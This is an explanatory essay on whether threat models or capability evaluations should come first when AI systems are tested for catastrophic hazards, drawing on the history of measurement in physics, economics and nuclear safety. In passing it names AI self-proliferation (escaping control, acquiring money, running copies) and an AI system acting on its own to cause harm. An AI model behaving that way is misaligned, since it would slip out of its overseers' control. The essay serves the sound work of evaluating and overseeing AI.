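# Threat models and capability evaluations: which should come first when testing AI for serious hazards

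## What are a threat model and a capability evaluation, and why does their order matter?

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do. A threat model is a qualitative account of how a particular harm would come about: who or what causes it, by which steps, against whom, and what prevents it now. AI developers and government institutes use both to judge whether a system could contribute to serious harm, for instance by helping someone break into a power company's computers. Researchers disagree about which should come first. Some think a test means little until someone has described the harm it relates to. Others want to start testing now, because AI systems improve quickly and a description of the harm may take a long time to write and still leave out the danger that matters.

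### The terms

Safety engineers distinguish hazards from risks. A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as an AI system that can write malicious software. A risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) gives the example of a language model that produces biased text. The biased text is the hazard, and it becomes a risk once she assigns it a severity ("critical") and a likelihood (between one in a thousand and one in ten).

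The word "threat" comes from computer security, where engineers ask how an attacker might damage the system they are protecting. AI testers mostly worry that the system itself might damage the world around it, so Khlaaf thinks safety engineering methods may suit them better than threat modelling. The AI field has kept the security term anyway. For example, a threat model might describe a resentful water company employee who uses an AI system to write code that spreads from his own machine to the computers controlling the pumps. Today, the company's security software would stop him at that step. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) uses "threat model" only for the broad category, in this case insiders with AI help, and calls a more detailed version that specifies the target and dates a "risk scenario".

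A capability evaluation measures what an AI system can do, rather than what it tends to do. Putting a system into a mock network and counting the machines it takes over is a capability evaluation, while watching whether it attacks the network without being asked tests what it tends to do. Testers can't let a system attack a real water company, so they use a proxy task, a safe and repeatable task that stands in for the harmful activity. Gekker and colleagues describe a typical one, in which the system receives a program with a flaw and passes if it exploits the flaw to find a hidden piece of text.

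Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a system's full ability, through prompts, tools or further training. It can greatly change a result. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited 5% of one common class of software flaw on a public test. When another team gave it better supporting software, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

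Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with the AI system than without it. If 10 of 50 novices complete a laboratory procedure using ordinary sources and 20 of another 50 complete it with the system's help, the uplift is 20 percentage points. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives the example of being able to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

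### Where the tests came from, and what depends on them

By 2023, researchers were already testing language models for gender and racial bias, truthfulness, toxic language and recitation of copyrighted text. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed extending these evaluations to much larger harms, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The team came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, the non-profit Alignment Research Center and several universities and institutes.

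They propose that testers find out whether a model has dangerous capabilities and, separately, whether it has a propensity to use them harmfully. They call the second test alignment evaluation. They list nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber offence, manipulation, weapons acquisition and "self-proliferation", meaning the ability to escape, earn money and run further AI systems. Their rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it pursues aims its developers did not intend.

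Some of this testing began before the paper appeared. ARC Evals, the team at the Alignment Research Center that later became METR, tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. OpenAI and its outside testers also tested GPT-4's skill at cyber operations and at buying certain chemicals.

Shevlane and colleagues do not say explicitly which should come first. They want a set of tests to cover as many plausible threat models as possible, which suggests that the threat models already exist. But they also say the whole method is limited by threat models that nobody has thought of. Their nine capabilities also read more like a list of hazards than of threat models. For example, the entry on cyber offence describes finding and exploiting weaknesses in software and evading detection, but it does not specify an attacker, a victim or the defences now in place.

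They said the results should inform whether and how a developer trains a new model, whether and how it releases the model, what it reports to outsiders, and how tightly it guards the model against theft. Much of this has since become practice. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), in which more than 100 experts survey the evidence, reports that companies and governments now rely partly on such tests for highly consequential release decisions. It also reports that twelve companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable systems. That year, several developers released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. These developers acted without proof of the danger, so their decisions depended a good deal on what they thought the tests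 had to rule out.

### Building, interpreting and acting

The slogan "threat model first" can mean that a threat model must exist before anyone builds a test, before anyone interprets the score, or before anyone acts on the score.

Gekker and colleagues consider an official who must decide whether to allow the release of an AI system and who worries about attacks on critical infrastructure. She could test dozens of cyber skills. But suppose the attackers she fears are software developers already employed at these facilities. They can program, they know the facility, and they have little need to research it from outside, so tests of those skills would tell her almost nothing. The remaining skill to test is moving from one machine on the network to more important ones while still running malicious code. She would plausibly have chosen different tests if she had been worried about an outside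 attacker.

People can obtain a score without knowing what it implies, so interpreting it is a separate matter. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a system which answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on further questions from that set. Nothing follows about a real attack, which does not consist of such questions. An earlier paper, *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart 2024), explains that a low score is reassuring only if success at the proxy task is necessary for success at the dangerous one. If an attacker has another route, the system can fail the proxy task and still be useful to him. Arguing that no such route exists is threat modelling, whether it is done before or after the test.

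The claim here is that nobody should act on a score alone, whether by restricting a model, clearing it for release, or halting its training. Even this claim is open to dispute. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026), which is about AI regulation in general, argues that action can sometimes be justified when more than one explanation remains possible, and that the evidence an assessor should demand depends on how severe an error could be, whether anyone could reverse it, and what the alternatives are.

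The claim that a threat model must come before a test is built is the most demanding. If it is met, the threat model will also exist by the time anyone reads the score or acts on it. But someone can believe that acting on a score requires a threat model without believing that building the test does. Suppose a tester at a government institute gives every new model the same two hundred programming puzzles, which she picked because they are hard and easy to mark, with no attacker in mind. The best score then jumps from 30% to 70%. She is glad to have the record and circulates it, but she will not advise delaying the model's release until colleagues who understand intrusions have worked out who could do what with this skill and what would stop them.

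Barnett and Thiergart hold a view close to hers. In *Declare and Justify* they write that evaluators should probably run their tests even when they cannot justify the underlying assumptions, including that the threat modelling is complete, but that developers should not then use the results to argue that a system is safe. They disagree with her about restrictions. They would let regulators halt development when a developer's justifications are inadequate, so on their view a missing threat model prevents a system from being cleared but not from being restricted.

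### Three positions on the order

One position is that testers should start with a threat model and work backwards to the tests. Its best-known advocate is Beth Barnes, the founder of METR. She told Filan in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* that her team starts from specific threat models and looks for the experiment that gives the most information about them, working step by step from the feared event to a task they can run repeatedly. Gekker and colleagues also call it optimal to design tests after threat modelling, because testers can then concentrate on the abilities that would make a critical difference to an attacker. Safety engineering offers some support by analogy. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how to argue that an AI system is safe, describes safety management as always beginning with the scope of a system and its hazards. Khlaaf argues that a general-purpose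 model has too many possible uses for anyone to assess its risks without a description of the conditions under which it will operate.

Another position is to measure broad abilities first and interpret the results later. Many developers already do a version of this, which the Frontier Model Forum calls a relative capability assessment. They compare a new model with an older one on tests of mathematics, scientific understanding and general problem-solving, on the grounds that these abilities correlate with performance in specialised fields. If the new model is broadly weaker than one the developer has already judged safe, it may need no closer examination. These general tests are quick, some work before a model has finished training, and they can catch jumps in ability that specialised tests miss. Barnett and Thiergart add that evaluations have value as basic science, because they show how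 abilities change with model size and training methods, and that they can give early warning of effects on society.

A third group would alternate. Testers begin with a rough threat model, build a test, and use the result to revise both. Gekker and colleagues prefer to start with the threat, but they concede that testers usually can't define every threat model in advance, and they recommend refining the threat models while developing the tests. They observe that in practice people often define the risk and work out the relevant capabilities at the same time. The Frontier Model Forum also describes threat modelling as iterative, and gives an example of a test informing a threat model. Experts may believe that hands-on laboratory skill is what most limits a novice trying to make a biological weapon today, and a developer can run an uplift study partly to find out whether they are right.

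### What each error costs

People who run a test before they know what it is for may waste their effort. This matters more for an uplift study, which takes expert staff, human participants and a good deal of time, than for an automated set of questions, which is easy to run. Richard Ngo (2024), in *Twitter thread on AI safety evals*, worries that much of the work on evaluations follows the pattern "Something must be done. This is something. Therefore this must be done." His first criterion is that testers can measure, with scientific rigour, what they are evaluating.

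Testing without a threat model can produce misleading results, which are worse than a wasted test. Gekker and colleagues give the example of testing whether a model can discover new weaknesses in software. If the weakness in the test also appeared in the model's training data, the model may only be remembering it. If it did not, a model with internet access may look it up. Cutting off the internet prevents this but makes the test less realistic, since real attackers have internet access. A tester who has not decided which attacker she cares about has no good way to choose among these versions, and she may report that the model can discover weaknesses when it cannot. Scores that exaggerate a danger can lead to needless restrictions on useful systems. They can also make people distrust the tests and ignore them later when the danger is real.

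The opposite error is to notice a hazard too late. Bengio and colleagues describe the general problem as an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Waiting for a threat model is one way of waiting for evidence. How much harm the wait does depends on how fast abilities emerge and whether anyone can undo a release. Barnett and Thiergart note that developers' plans rely on a gap between the first warning signs and the dangerous ability itself, and that nobody has a method for predicting how long the gap will be or whether there will be one. If it is short, a test that is six months late may come after the ability has emerged. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to run it, nobody can recall them.

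People who measure early and people who wait can each make either error. A badly aimed test that returns a low score can delay the discovery of a hazard because it gives decision-makers a reason to stop looking. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues listed this kind of overtrust among the limitations of evaluation. A careful threat model can also delay discovery if it omits the route that an attacker, or an AI system acting on its own, eventually takes, because testers who follow it won't have built a test for that route.

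## Did other sciences understand first and measure later?

People who want threat models before tests can appeal to the history of physics. In an influential 1961 essay, *The Function of Measurement in Modern Physical Science*, the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists learned to measure things usefully only once they had a good qualitative grasp of them. Thermometry, business statistics and nuclear safety fit this account less neatly than his own examples do.

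### Kuhn on theories and numbers

Kuhn disputed the impression textbooks give that measurements are stubborn facts and theories must conform to them. As Fisher recounts in *Kuhn and Measurement*, Kuhn thought textbooks give this impression because they are meant to familiarise students with a theory and show them how closely measurements should agree with it. In research journals, he found scientists struggling to bring their numbers into line with a theory they already believed. He called most measurement in the natural sciences "mopping up" because it consolidates a theoretical breakthrough that has already happened.

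One of Kuhn's examples comes from chemistry. In the early 1800s, John Dalton's atomic theory implied that when two elements form more than one compound, the weights involved are in simple whole-number ratios. Joseph Proust, an excellent experimenter, had measured the oxygen in two oxides of copper and got a ratio of 1.47 to 1, where Dalton's theory required 2 to 1. Over the following decades, chemists learned to do analyses that gave the simple ratios, which they could do because they knew from the theory what to aim for. *Theory precedes measurement* (Andrich, 1998) quotes a passage in which Kuhn wrote that scientists often fail to get results that match a theory until they know "what numbers they should be making nature yield."

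Kuhn's discussion of the pendulum, which Bokulich and Bocchi explain in *Kuhn's '5th Law of Thermodynamics'*, helps justify using theory to correct measurements, though this can sound like cheating. Newton's theory describes an ideal pendulum. A laboratory pendulum hangs from a string that has weight and stretches a little, its bob has some size, and the air slows it down. Someone who ignores these differences will get only rough agreement with the theory. Good physicists were still working out how to allow for them long after Newton. Someone with no theory would be worse off, because she couldn't tell which features of the swing to correct for and which to explain.

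Kuhn thought measurement was very good at exposing anomalies. He quoted a laboratory saying that "no experiment gives quite the expected numerical result." Most discrepancies go away when someone fixes the instrument or notices an approximation in the theory. The few that remain after everybody has checked show scientists where to look for something new. Bokulich and Bocchi give the example of Neptune, which astronomers discovered because Uranus was not following the orbit Newton's theory predicted. Scientists in different fields tolerate discrepancies of different sizes. Kuhn noted that spectroscopists expected agreement to six or eight digits, while people working on the brightness of stars were often content with agreement within a factor of ten.

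He concluded that a field normally needs a lot of qualitative research, both experimental and theoretical, before measurement becomes fruitful, and that telling scientists in a young field to measure may just waste their time. He wrote that the road from scientific law to measurement "can rarely be traveled in the reverse direction."

His cases come mostly from parts of physics and chemistry that had, or soon acquired, a strong theory, so it is unclear how far they apply to a field without one. His argument about anomalies also has a gap, because the expectation that an anomaly violates can come from other measurements as well as from theory, as Bokulich and Bocchi point out. In 1929 the physicist Raymond Birge compared three ways of determining the speed of light. One gave 299,796 kilometres per second with a stated error of 4, and another gave 299,700 with a stated error of 30. A third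 had given 299,710, until Birge reworked the original data and got 299,790. He could see that something was wrong without a new theory of light, because the measurements disagreed by more than their errors allowed. The tester in the last section, whose programming puzzles jump from 30% to 70%, is in a similar position. Her expectation comes from earlier models, and she can tell from the jump where to look, but not whether anyone is in danger.

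### How thermometers became trustworthy

Kuhn observed that many early experiments with thermometers read more like investigations of the thermometer than of heat. In the philosopher Hasok Chang's book-length account, *Inventing Temperature*, scientists had useful measurements well before they had a theory to explain them.

People first judged temperature by touch, which is unreliable. Lukewarm water feels warm to a hand that has been in ice and cool to one that has been in a hot bath. In the early 1600s experimenters began to use thermoscopes, glass tubes in which air or a liquid expands when it warms. A thermoscope had no numerical scale, so it could show only that one thing was hotter than another. People had reason to trust it because it usually agreed with touch, and to prefer it when the two disagreed because it was steadier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in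 Science* uses the term "ordinal" for a scale that gives only an order. Its example is the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, on which the step from 1 to 2 need not equal the step from 9 to 10.

To put numbers on the tube, experimenters needed fixed points, meaning events that always happen at the same temperature. The boiling of water, an obvious candidate, varies with conditions. Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, and in a very clean glass vessel it can heat well past its usual boiling point before it bubbles. Experimenters got more consistent readings by specifying the air pressure and holding the thermometer in the steam instead of the water.

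An instrument maker could mark freezing as 0 and boiling as 100, then divide the space between them into equal steps. This assumes that the liquid expands evenly, and different liquids don't expand alike. NYU lecture notes on Chang's book reproduce a comparison of three thermometers that agree at 0 and 100. When the mercury one reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26.

To find out whether mercury expands evenly with temperature, you would have to plot its volume against the true temperature, and for that you would need a thermometer you already trusted. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means having to do with laws). If you can't observe a quantity directly, you infer it from something you can observe, using a law that connects the two. But you can't establish that law by experiment without already having values for the quantity.

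The Genevan scientist Jean-André De Luc tried to get around this in the eighteenth century by mixing water. Equal amounts of freezing and boiling water should mix to 50 degrees, and the mercury thermometer read closest to that. His critics replied that this assumed water needs the same heat to warm by one degree whether it is cold or hot, which nobody could check without a good thermometer.

In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault stopped relying on theories of heat and instead required only that thermometers of the same type agree with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different pressures agreed well, so he chose air. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* describes Regnault's requirement, which he called comparability, as a minimal condition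 for treating something as a measurable quantity. Without it, the same bath of oil would have a different temperature depending on which thermometer was used.

Regnault could reject a type of thermometer this way, but he couldn't prove that the remaining one was correct. According to the NYU notes, he never established that air expands evenly with temperature, and his comparisons went up to only about 340°C. The theory came last, when William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed a definition of temperature in 1848 based on the physics of heat engines rather than on any particular substance. He and James Joule then used experiments on gases to estimate how far a real air thermometer departed from that definition. Calling one thing twice as hot as another is meaningful only on a scale with a true zero, such as the one now named after Kelvin, so something at 60°C is not twice as hot as something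 at 30°C.

Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. In The HPS Podcast's summary, inquirers begin from an imperfect position and use what they find to correct it. Sensation gave people a reason to trust thermoscopes, which they then used to find where sensation misleads. They could start without solving the circularity, and it became less of a problem with each round.

This history supports alternating between threat models and tests more than it supports finishing one before starting the other. Kuhn is right that qualitative work came first, because experimenters had to rank things as hotter or colder and find fixed points before thermometer readings meant much. But they measured temperature for more than a century before they had an adequate theory of it, and they could not have developed that theory without the measurements.

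AI testers can borrow Regnault's requirement without any threat model. Suppose two sets of hacking puzzles both claim to measure general hacking skill, and one ranks model A well above model B while the other ranks them the other way round. Then at least one set is measuring something else. Agreement proves much less. In the eighteenth century the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much small pieces of clay shrank, and his critics favoured other methods that gave different answers. According to the NYU notes, Chang judges each of those methods to have been as poorly established as Wedgwood's, with their agreement as their main strength. Ten sets of puzzles may agree because they all measure hacking skill, or because the solutions to all ten are on the internet. (Whether a test measures the concept it claims to measure is what social scientists call construct validity.)

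### The quarrel over business cycles

The economists Arthur Burns and Wesley Mitchell published *Measuring Business Cycles* in 1946, after years of work at the National Bureau of Economic Research. They wanted to observe past booms and slumps as closely as they could before trying again to explain them. They first defined a business cycle as a roughly simultaneous expansion in many economic activities followed by a similarly general contraction, together lasting from more than one year to ten or twelve. For each series of figures, they marked the peaks and troughs, summarised each cycle as nine successive averages, and recorded how closely the series moved with the economy as a whole. Mitchell recalled in *Our Methods of Measuring Cyclical Behavior* (1951) that Burns had made many improvements to the method and put it through numerous tests.

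Koopmans (1947), in *Measurement Without Theory*, reviewed Burns and Mitchell's book and gave the dispute its name. He began with the best example he could think of for measuring first. Tycho Brahe spent years recording the positions of the planets while believing that they moved in circles. Johannes Kepler found from such records that the orbits are ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained why. Koopmans thought Burns and Mitchell had made an important contribution to the "Kepler stage" of economics, but he disagreed with them about whether economists should finish that stage before beginning Newton's.

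Koopmans's complaint about the choice of data also comes up in threat modelling. When Burns and Mitchell looked for changes in business cycles over time, they used seven American series, including pig iron production, orders for railway freight cars and the interest rate on short-notice loans. They briefly defended the choice by saying that theorists stressed these activities and that the records were long. Koopmans replied that nobody can tell which series are relevant without some idea of what causes the fluctuations and how they affect people. Large swings in the short-notice interest rate may hardly matter if employment stays steady.

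Koopmans was more worried about policy. The figures an economist sees are the joint effect of what consumers, firms, banks and governments all do, so a pattern in them will last only as long as each of those behaviours does. Someone who has the pattern without the explanation has what he called "an instrument of unknown reliability". Burns and Mitchell, for example, found that pig iron production and freight car orders began to recover before the rest of the economy in early cycles but not in later ones. A government that used them as an early signal would have learned that the signal had stopped working only when it failed. Koopmans suspected that part of the change might be an artifact of slower growth in these industries, since Burns and Mitchell located the turning points without first removing the long-term trend.

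Koopmans also thought they were wasting information. They reduced decades of monthly figures to a few measures per cycle, and with so few cycles to compare, random variation nearly hid any systematic change. An economist who is willing to assume something about how people behave, and about how chance affects the figures, can learn much more from them. Koopmans admitted that such conclusions are only as good as the assumptions, which the same data often can't test.

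Rutledge Vining replied in 1949 in *Koopmans on the choice of variables to be studied*. He pointed out that the theory Koopmans wanted to start from, in which the behaviour of individual consumers and firms explains the whole economy, had not yet been shown to work. He also distinguished between testing a hypothesis and finding one. Koopmans's statistical methods are well suited to testing, but they don't supply the hypothesis, and Vining thought economists still had a good deal of exploring to do. Hongo's *T.C. Koopmans "Measurement without Theory" (1947)* lists a response from Koopmans that year and then another from Vining.

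Vining and Koopmans each seem right about a different use of measurement. Vining is persuasive about exploration, and descriptive measurement has lasted: the National Bureau still dates American recessions by looking for peaks and troughs across many series. Koopmans is persuasive about action, because a list of peaks and troughs can't show what will happen if the government cuts taxes. He also noticed that economists differ from Kepler in ways that weaken the case for pure measurement. Newton could draw on Galileo's experiments as well as Kepler's orbits, while economists can't experiment on a whole economy, so they can't easily separate causes by varying one at a time. Economists also know more about why people buy and sell than Kepler knew about why planets move, and it would be odd not to use that knowledge. People who test AI systems for hacking have similar knowledge available, since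 they can ask a professional intruder how she works.

### Drawing reactor accidents before counting them

When engineers in the 1970s estimated the chance of a core melt, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and melts, no commercial reactor had ever had one. Until then, the approach to reactor safety had been qualitative. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes it as planning for a set of specified accidents, designing conservatively and providing several layers of defence. In 1957 a government study team had estimated how bad a large accident could be, but didn't think it could estimate how likely one was.

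The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 *Reactor Safety Study*, usually called WASH-1400, estimated both. Its team, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, began by drawing accident sequences. An event tree starts from a problem, such as a broken pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts from a failure and works backward to everything that could cause it, joining the causes with "and" and "or" gates. For example, if either of two parallel valves can carry the water, both have to fail closed to block the flow, so their failures meet at an "and" gate.

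The team could draw all this without any numbers. They then estimated how often each part fails, using records from similar equipment where they had them and models or expert judgement where they didn't. They combined these estimates through the tree. Suppose a pump fails one time in 100 when needed, and so does its backup. If the failures are independent, both will fail one time in 10,000. But if there is a one in 1,000 chance of a flood that stops both pumps, the chance that both fail is about ten times higher. Engineers call this a common cause failure, and it is easy to miss.

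In 1977 the Commission asked seven outside experts to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the method of trees sound and wanted regulators to use it more. They couldn't tell whether the estimated probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure that the stated margins of error were far too narrow. The study had too little data, used some incorrect statistical methods, and handled common cause failures badly. It also did not account for operators' ability to improvise, as they had during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant. That omission would make its estimates too high.

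The trees had limits too. Nobody can draw every possible sequence, so something may always be missing. Some events also fit badly into branches, such as a valve that leaks instead of being open or closed, or a fire that can be small or large and go out early or late. Even so, Lewis and colleagues recommended using the trees where data were too poor for reliable probabilities. They said engineers should lay out the sequences, say what they don't know, and feel no pressure to quantify beyond rough bounds. The exercise had already shown that a problem with certain valves was the main contributor to core melt in one type of reactor, and the owners of the affected reactors had dealt with it.

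Not everyone accepted the verdict on the numbers. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study had most likely overstated the risk by a factor of 12, though it agreed that the error margins were too small, by a factor of 13. A 1981 article, *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction*, cites an industry report that said the margins were perhaps too narrow but not necessarily "greatly" so. Frank von Hippel, a member of the review group, however, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that the chance of a core melt was well below the limit already set by experience.

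The Commission accepted the review and told its staff to be cautious with the method. One official later recalled in a Nuclear Regulatory Commission history that the decision "had a chilling effect on the staff."

Then, in March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The pumps that supplied water to its steam generators stopped. A relief valve opened, as it should have, but then stuck open, and the reactor slowly lost cooling water. The operators mistakenly thought there was too much water and cut back the emergency supply.

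Six months before the accident at Three Mile Island, Lewis and colleagues wrote that WASH-1400 had found disturbances in normal operation, small leaks and human error to be important contributors to the risk. They complained that the Commission's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this. All three occurred at Three Mile Island. WASH-1400 hadn't predicted the accident in detail, but it had identified the kinds of failure involved, and regulators could have acted on that without believing any of its absolute probabilities.

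This is a good case for qualitative work, though it also relied on rough estimates. A diagram can show both a small leak and a large pipe break, but the team needed at least a rough idea of how often each would happen to learn that the small leak deserved more attention. Lewis and colleagues accordingly had more confidence in the study's findings on the relative importance of different sequences than in its absolute probabilities.

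The accident gave only limited evidence about those absolute numbers. WASH-1400 had put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Assuming a round figure of 500 reactor-years of American commercial experience by 1979, the chance of at least one melt was about 2.5% at that rate and about 22% at a rate ten times higher. The accident therefore counts against the estimate, and it would have been even more surprising if the estimate was already 12 times too high. But one event isn't enough to estimate the true rate well, and this one was a partial melt in a plant of a different design from the two that Rasmussen's team had analysed.

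### Hazards without a history

Like the reactor engineers, AI testers have no past cases to count for the worst harms they worry about. The advice to draw the sequences and leave the probabilities blank where necessary seems to apply well to AI testing. A threat model in which an employee uses an AI system to get from his own machine to the water pumps is a small event tree, and a tester can use it to choose what to measure without knowing how many such employees there are.

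The tree will be less complete than a reactor's, however. Reactor engineers have the blueprints and plan for parts that fail, whereas an attacker deliberately looks for ways around safeguards. If the attacker later gets a better AI system than the testers had in mind, the testers will have to redraw the tree.

Koopmans's warning about unexplained patterns becomes more serious when conditions change within months. Suppose that over two years the models that score above 60% on some test are also the ones that criminals find useful. That pattern depends on what software the victims run, how skilled the criminals are and which tools they connect to the model. If any of these changes, the 60% threshold may no longer identify the models that criminals find useful, and the score alone will not show that this has happened.

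On the other hand, AI testers can do experiments that economists can't. They can give one model the same task with and without internet access, and they can retest last year's model if the developer has kept it. This weakens one argument for measuring everything now, which is that the record will otherwise be lost. But some measurements can't be made later, just as Tycho couldn't go back and record the position of Mars on a night he had missed. Nobody will be able to find out how well novices did at a laboratory procedure before they had ever used an AI system, or how many hospitals blocked an intrusion in a year when nobody was counting.

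The main reason to be careful with the thermometer as a model is that it took nearly two and a half centuries to get from the first thermoscopes to Kelvin, and the way water boils did not change in that time. AI testers who want to improve their tests by repeated correction have to do it quickly, on systems that keep changing. That favours cheap tests and rough threat models that people are willing to discard. It also favours writing down a forecast before each new model arrives, because testers can recognise an anomaly only if they already have an expectation. They can base that forecast on earlier models before anyone has a theory.

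The harm a premature number does also depends on who uses it. Proust's ratio of 1.47 to 1 misled a few chemists at most. The executive summary of WASH-1400 was by far the part that the public and policymakers read most, and Lewis and colleagues found that it did not stress enough how uncertain the probabilities were. People had used the study to judge whether the risks of reactors were acceptable, but its numbers were not good enough to settle that.

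## What do social science methods require before a measurement?

Kuhn described what physicists and chemists had done. Social scientists who write about method go further and say that researchers should form a concept of a thing before they count it. This rule makes sense because nobody can observe democracy or intelligence directly, and people often mean different things by these words. The same is true of many things AI testers want to measure, including the ability to persuade.

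### Concepts before counting

The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld did much to spread survey research and statistics in American sociology after the Second World War, but his 1951 essay with Allen Barton put a qualitative step before any measurement. They wrote that before we can rank people by some attribute, or even say who has it, "we must form the concept of that variable" (quoted in Mohr and Ghaziani 2014, *Problems and prospects of measurement in the study of culture*). Lazarsfeld and Barton thought researchers usually form a concept by combining many particular experiences into a category that promises to help them understand and control events.

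They thought classification was continuous with the most rigorous measurement, with rankings and simple indices in between. But they thought much social research was still at the exploratory stage. An investigator asking what goes on in a situation has no ready-made categories, so she has to formulate some first.

Methodologists now call a study that plans for this an exploratory sequential design. Researchers interview or observe a small number of people, use what they learn to write a questionnaire or test, and then give it to a larger sample. For example, a team that wants to measure how much AI systems help fraudsters might begin by interviewing police investigators. If the investigators say that anyone can write the opening message but the hard part is keeping up dozens of friendly conversations for weeks, the team should test long conversations rather than single emails. A weakness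 of the design is that investigators can describe only the frauds they have seen.

The political scientist Giovanni Sartori applied the rule to comparisons between countries in "Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics" (1970). He thought his colleagues were hurrying to quantify while their concepts were getting vaguer. To cover more countries, they stretched their terms until the terms excluded very little. For example, a researcher might count both citizens who choose to campaign and people whom a dictatorship marches to a rally as "participants". She will get a figure for every country, but the figures will measure different things. Sartori's remedy was a "ladder of abstraction". To cover more cases, a researcher should move up to a concept with fewer defining properties. To say something specific, she should add properties and accept that fewer cases will fit.

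The psychologist S. S. Stevens provides the best counterexample to the rule. In the 1930s a British committee of physicists and psychologists considered whether anyone could measure sensations such as loudness. As Mohr and Ghaziani recount, one member objected that a law about the intensity of sensations was meaningless until somebody explained what it meant to add two sensations together. Stevens built a loudness scale anyway. He then developed a theory of measurement that covered what scientists like him were already doing, and came to count any consistent rule for assigning numerals to things as a form of measurement.

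Stevens showed that people can demand too much theory too early. He lacked an agreed theory of how numbers apply to sensations, but he did have a concept of loudness, since his listeners knew what it was for one sound to be louder than another. His definition of measurement is also very loose, because any AI test with a fixed scoring rule meets it, whatever the test is about.

### Checking a measure when there is no right answer

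An employer can check a typing test by watching people type, but psychologists have nothing so direct to compare with a personality test. In "Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed that researchers state how a trait should relate to other things, then check whether the scores fit. If a questionnaire measures anxiety, students should probably score higher the day before an exam than during the holidays. If they don't, something is wrong with the questionnaire or with the researcher's idea of anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl accepted that this set of expected relations would be incomplete at first and that researchers would add to it as results arrived.

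*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats an AI system's abilities as constructs in this sense. Scores on different tests of one ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity) and be distinguishable from scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). In the simplest statistical model, a score is the underlying ability multiplied by a weight for how strongly the test depends on it, plus an error specific to that test. If two mathematics tests depend on the same ability with weights of 0.8 and 0.7 on a standardised scale, and nothing else connects them, their scores should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

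Regnault required thermometers to agree with each other, which was a demand for convergence. Testing discriminant validity would help with the ten sets of hacking puzzles, whose scores may agree only because all the solutions are on the internet. A tester could check whether the scores correlate with a model's ability to recite published solutions as strongly as they correlate with each other. If they do, she has little reason to think they measure hacking ability.

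### Four levels from an idea to a score

People who disagree about a score may disagree about what a word means or about whether the test captures that meaning. The political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier wanted researchers to keep these disputes separate, and their *Measurement Validity* (2001) distinguishes four levels. The background concept is the whole range of meanings people attach to a word. The systematized concept is the specific formulation a researcher adopts, usually with an explicit definition. Below that are the indicators, which are the procedures for scoring cases, and then the scores themselves.

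Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, adapt this scheme to AI and call the third level measurement instruments. Their main example is text that demeans social groups. They first choose the groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They then search the research literature for linguistic patterns that demean people, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease, and define the amount of demeaning text as the number of times these patterns occur. They decide who will do the counting, and write instructions for them, only after these steps. This lets people who can't read code take part at the second level. A disabled person might point out, for example, that the list of patterns doesn't include calling disabled people "inspirational".

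Wallach and colleagues argue that machine learning researchers often appear to go straight from the background concept to the instrument. Two widely used tests of stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, give a general definition of a stereotype and then rely on crowdworkers' own understanding of it. The crowdworkers may disagree about whether a true generalisation counts. People also use two mathematics tests to measure "mathematical reasoning", although one test's makers describe its subject as problem-solving ability and the other's have in mind AI's potential contributions to mathematical research. On some tests of mathematical reasoning, a model's scores correlate with how often particular numbers appear in its training data, which should have nothing to do with reasoning.

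Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence about whether a measure is valid, including convergent and discriminant validity. A measure has face validity if it looks reasonable to the people who examine it, and content validity if it covers the important parts of the concept and nothing else. It has hypothesis validity if the scores confirm something people already know about the concept, and predictive validity if they predict something outside the concept that ought to go with it. Consequential validity concerns what happens when people use the measure. For instance, a company that suppresses everything its test marks as demeaning might censor answers to people from these groups who ask for advice about their own lives. Wallach and colleagues add that evidence from one context may not apply in another, so testers have to check validity again whenever they use an old test for a new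 purpose.

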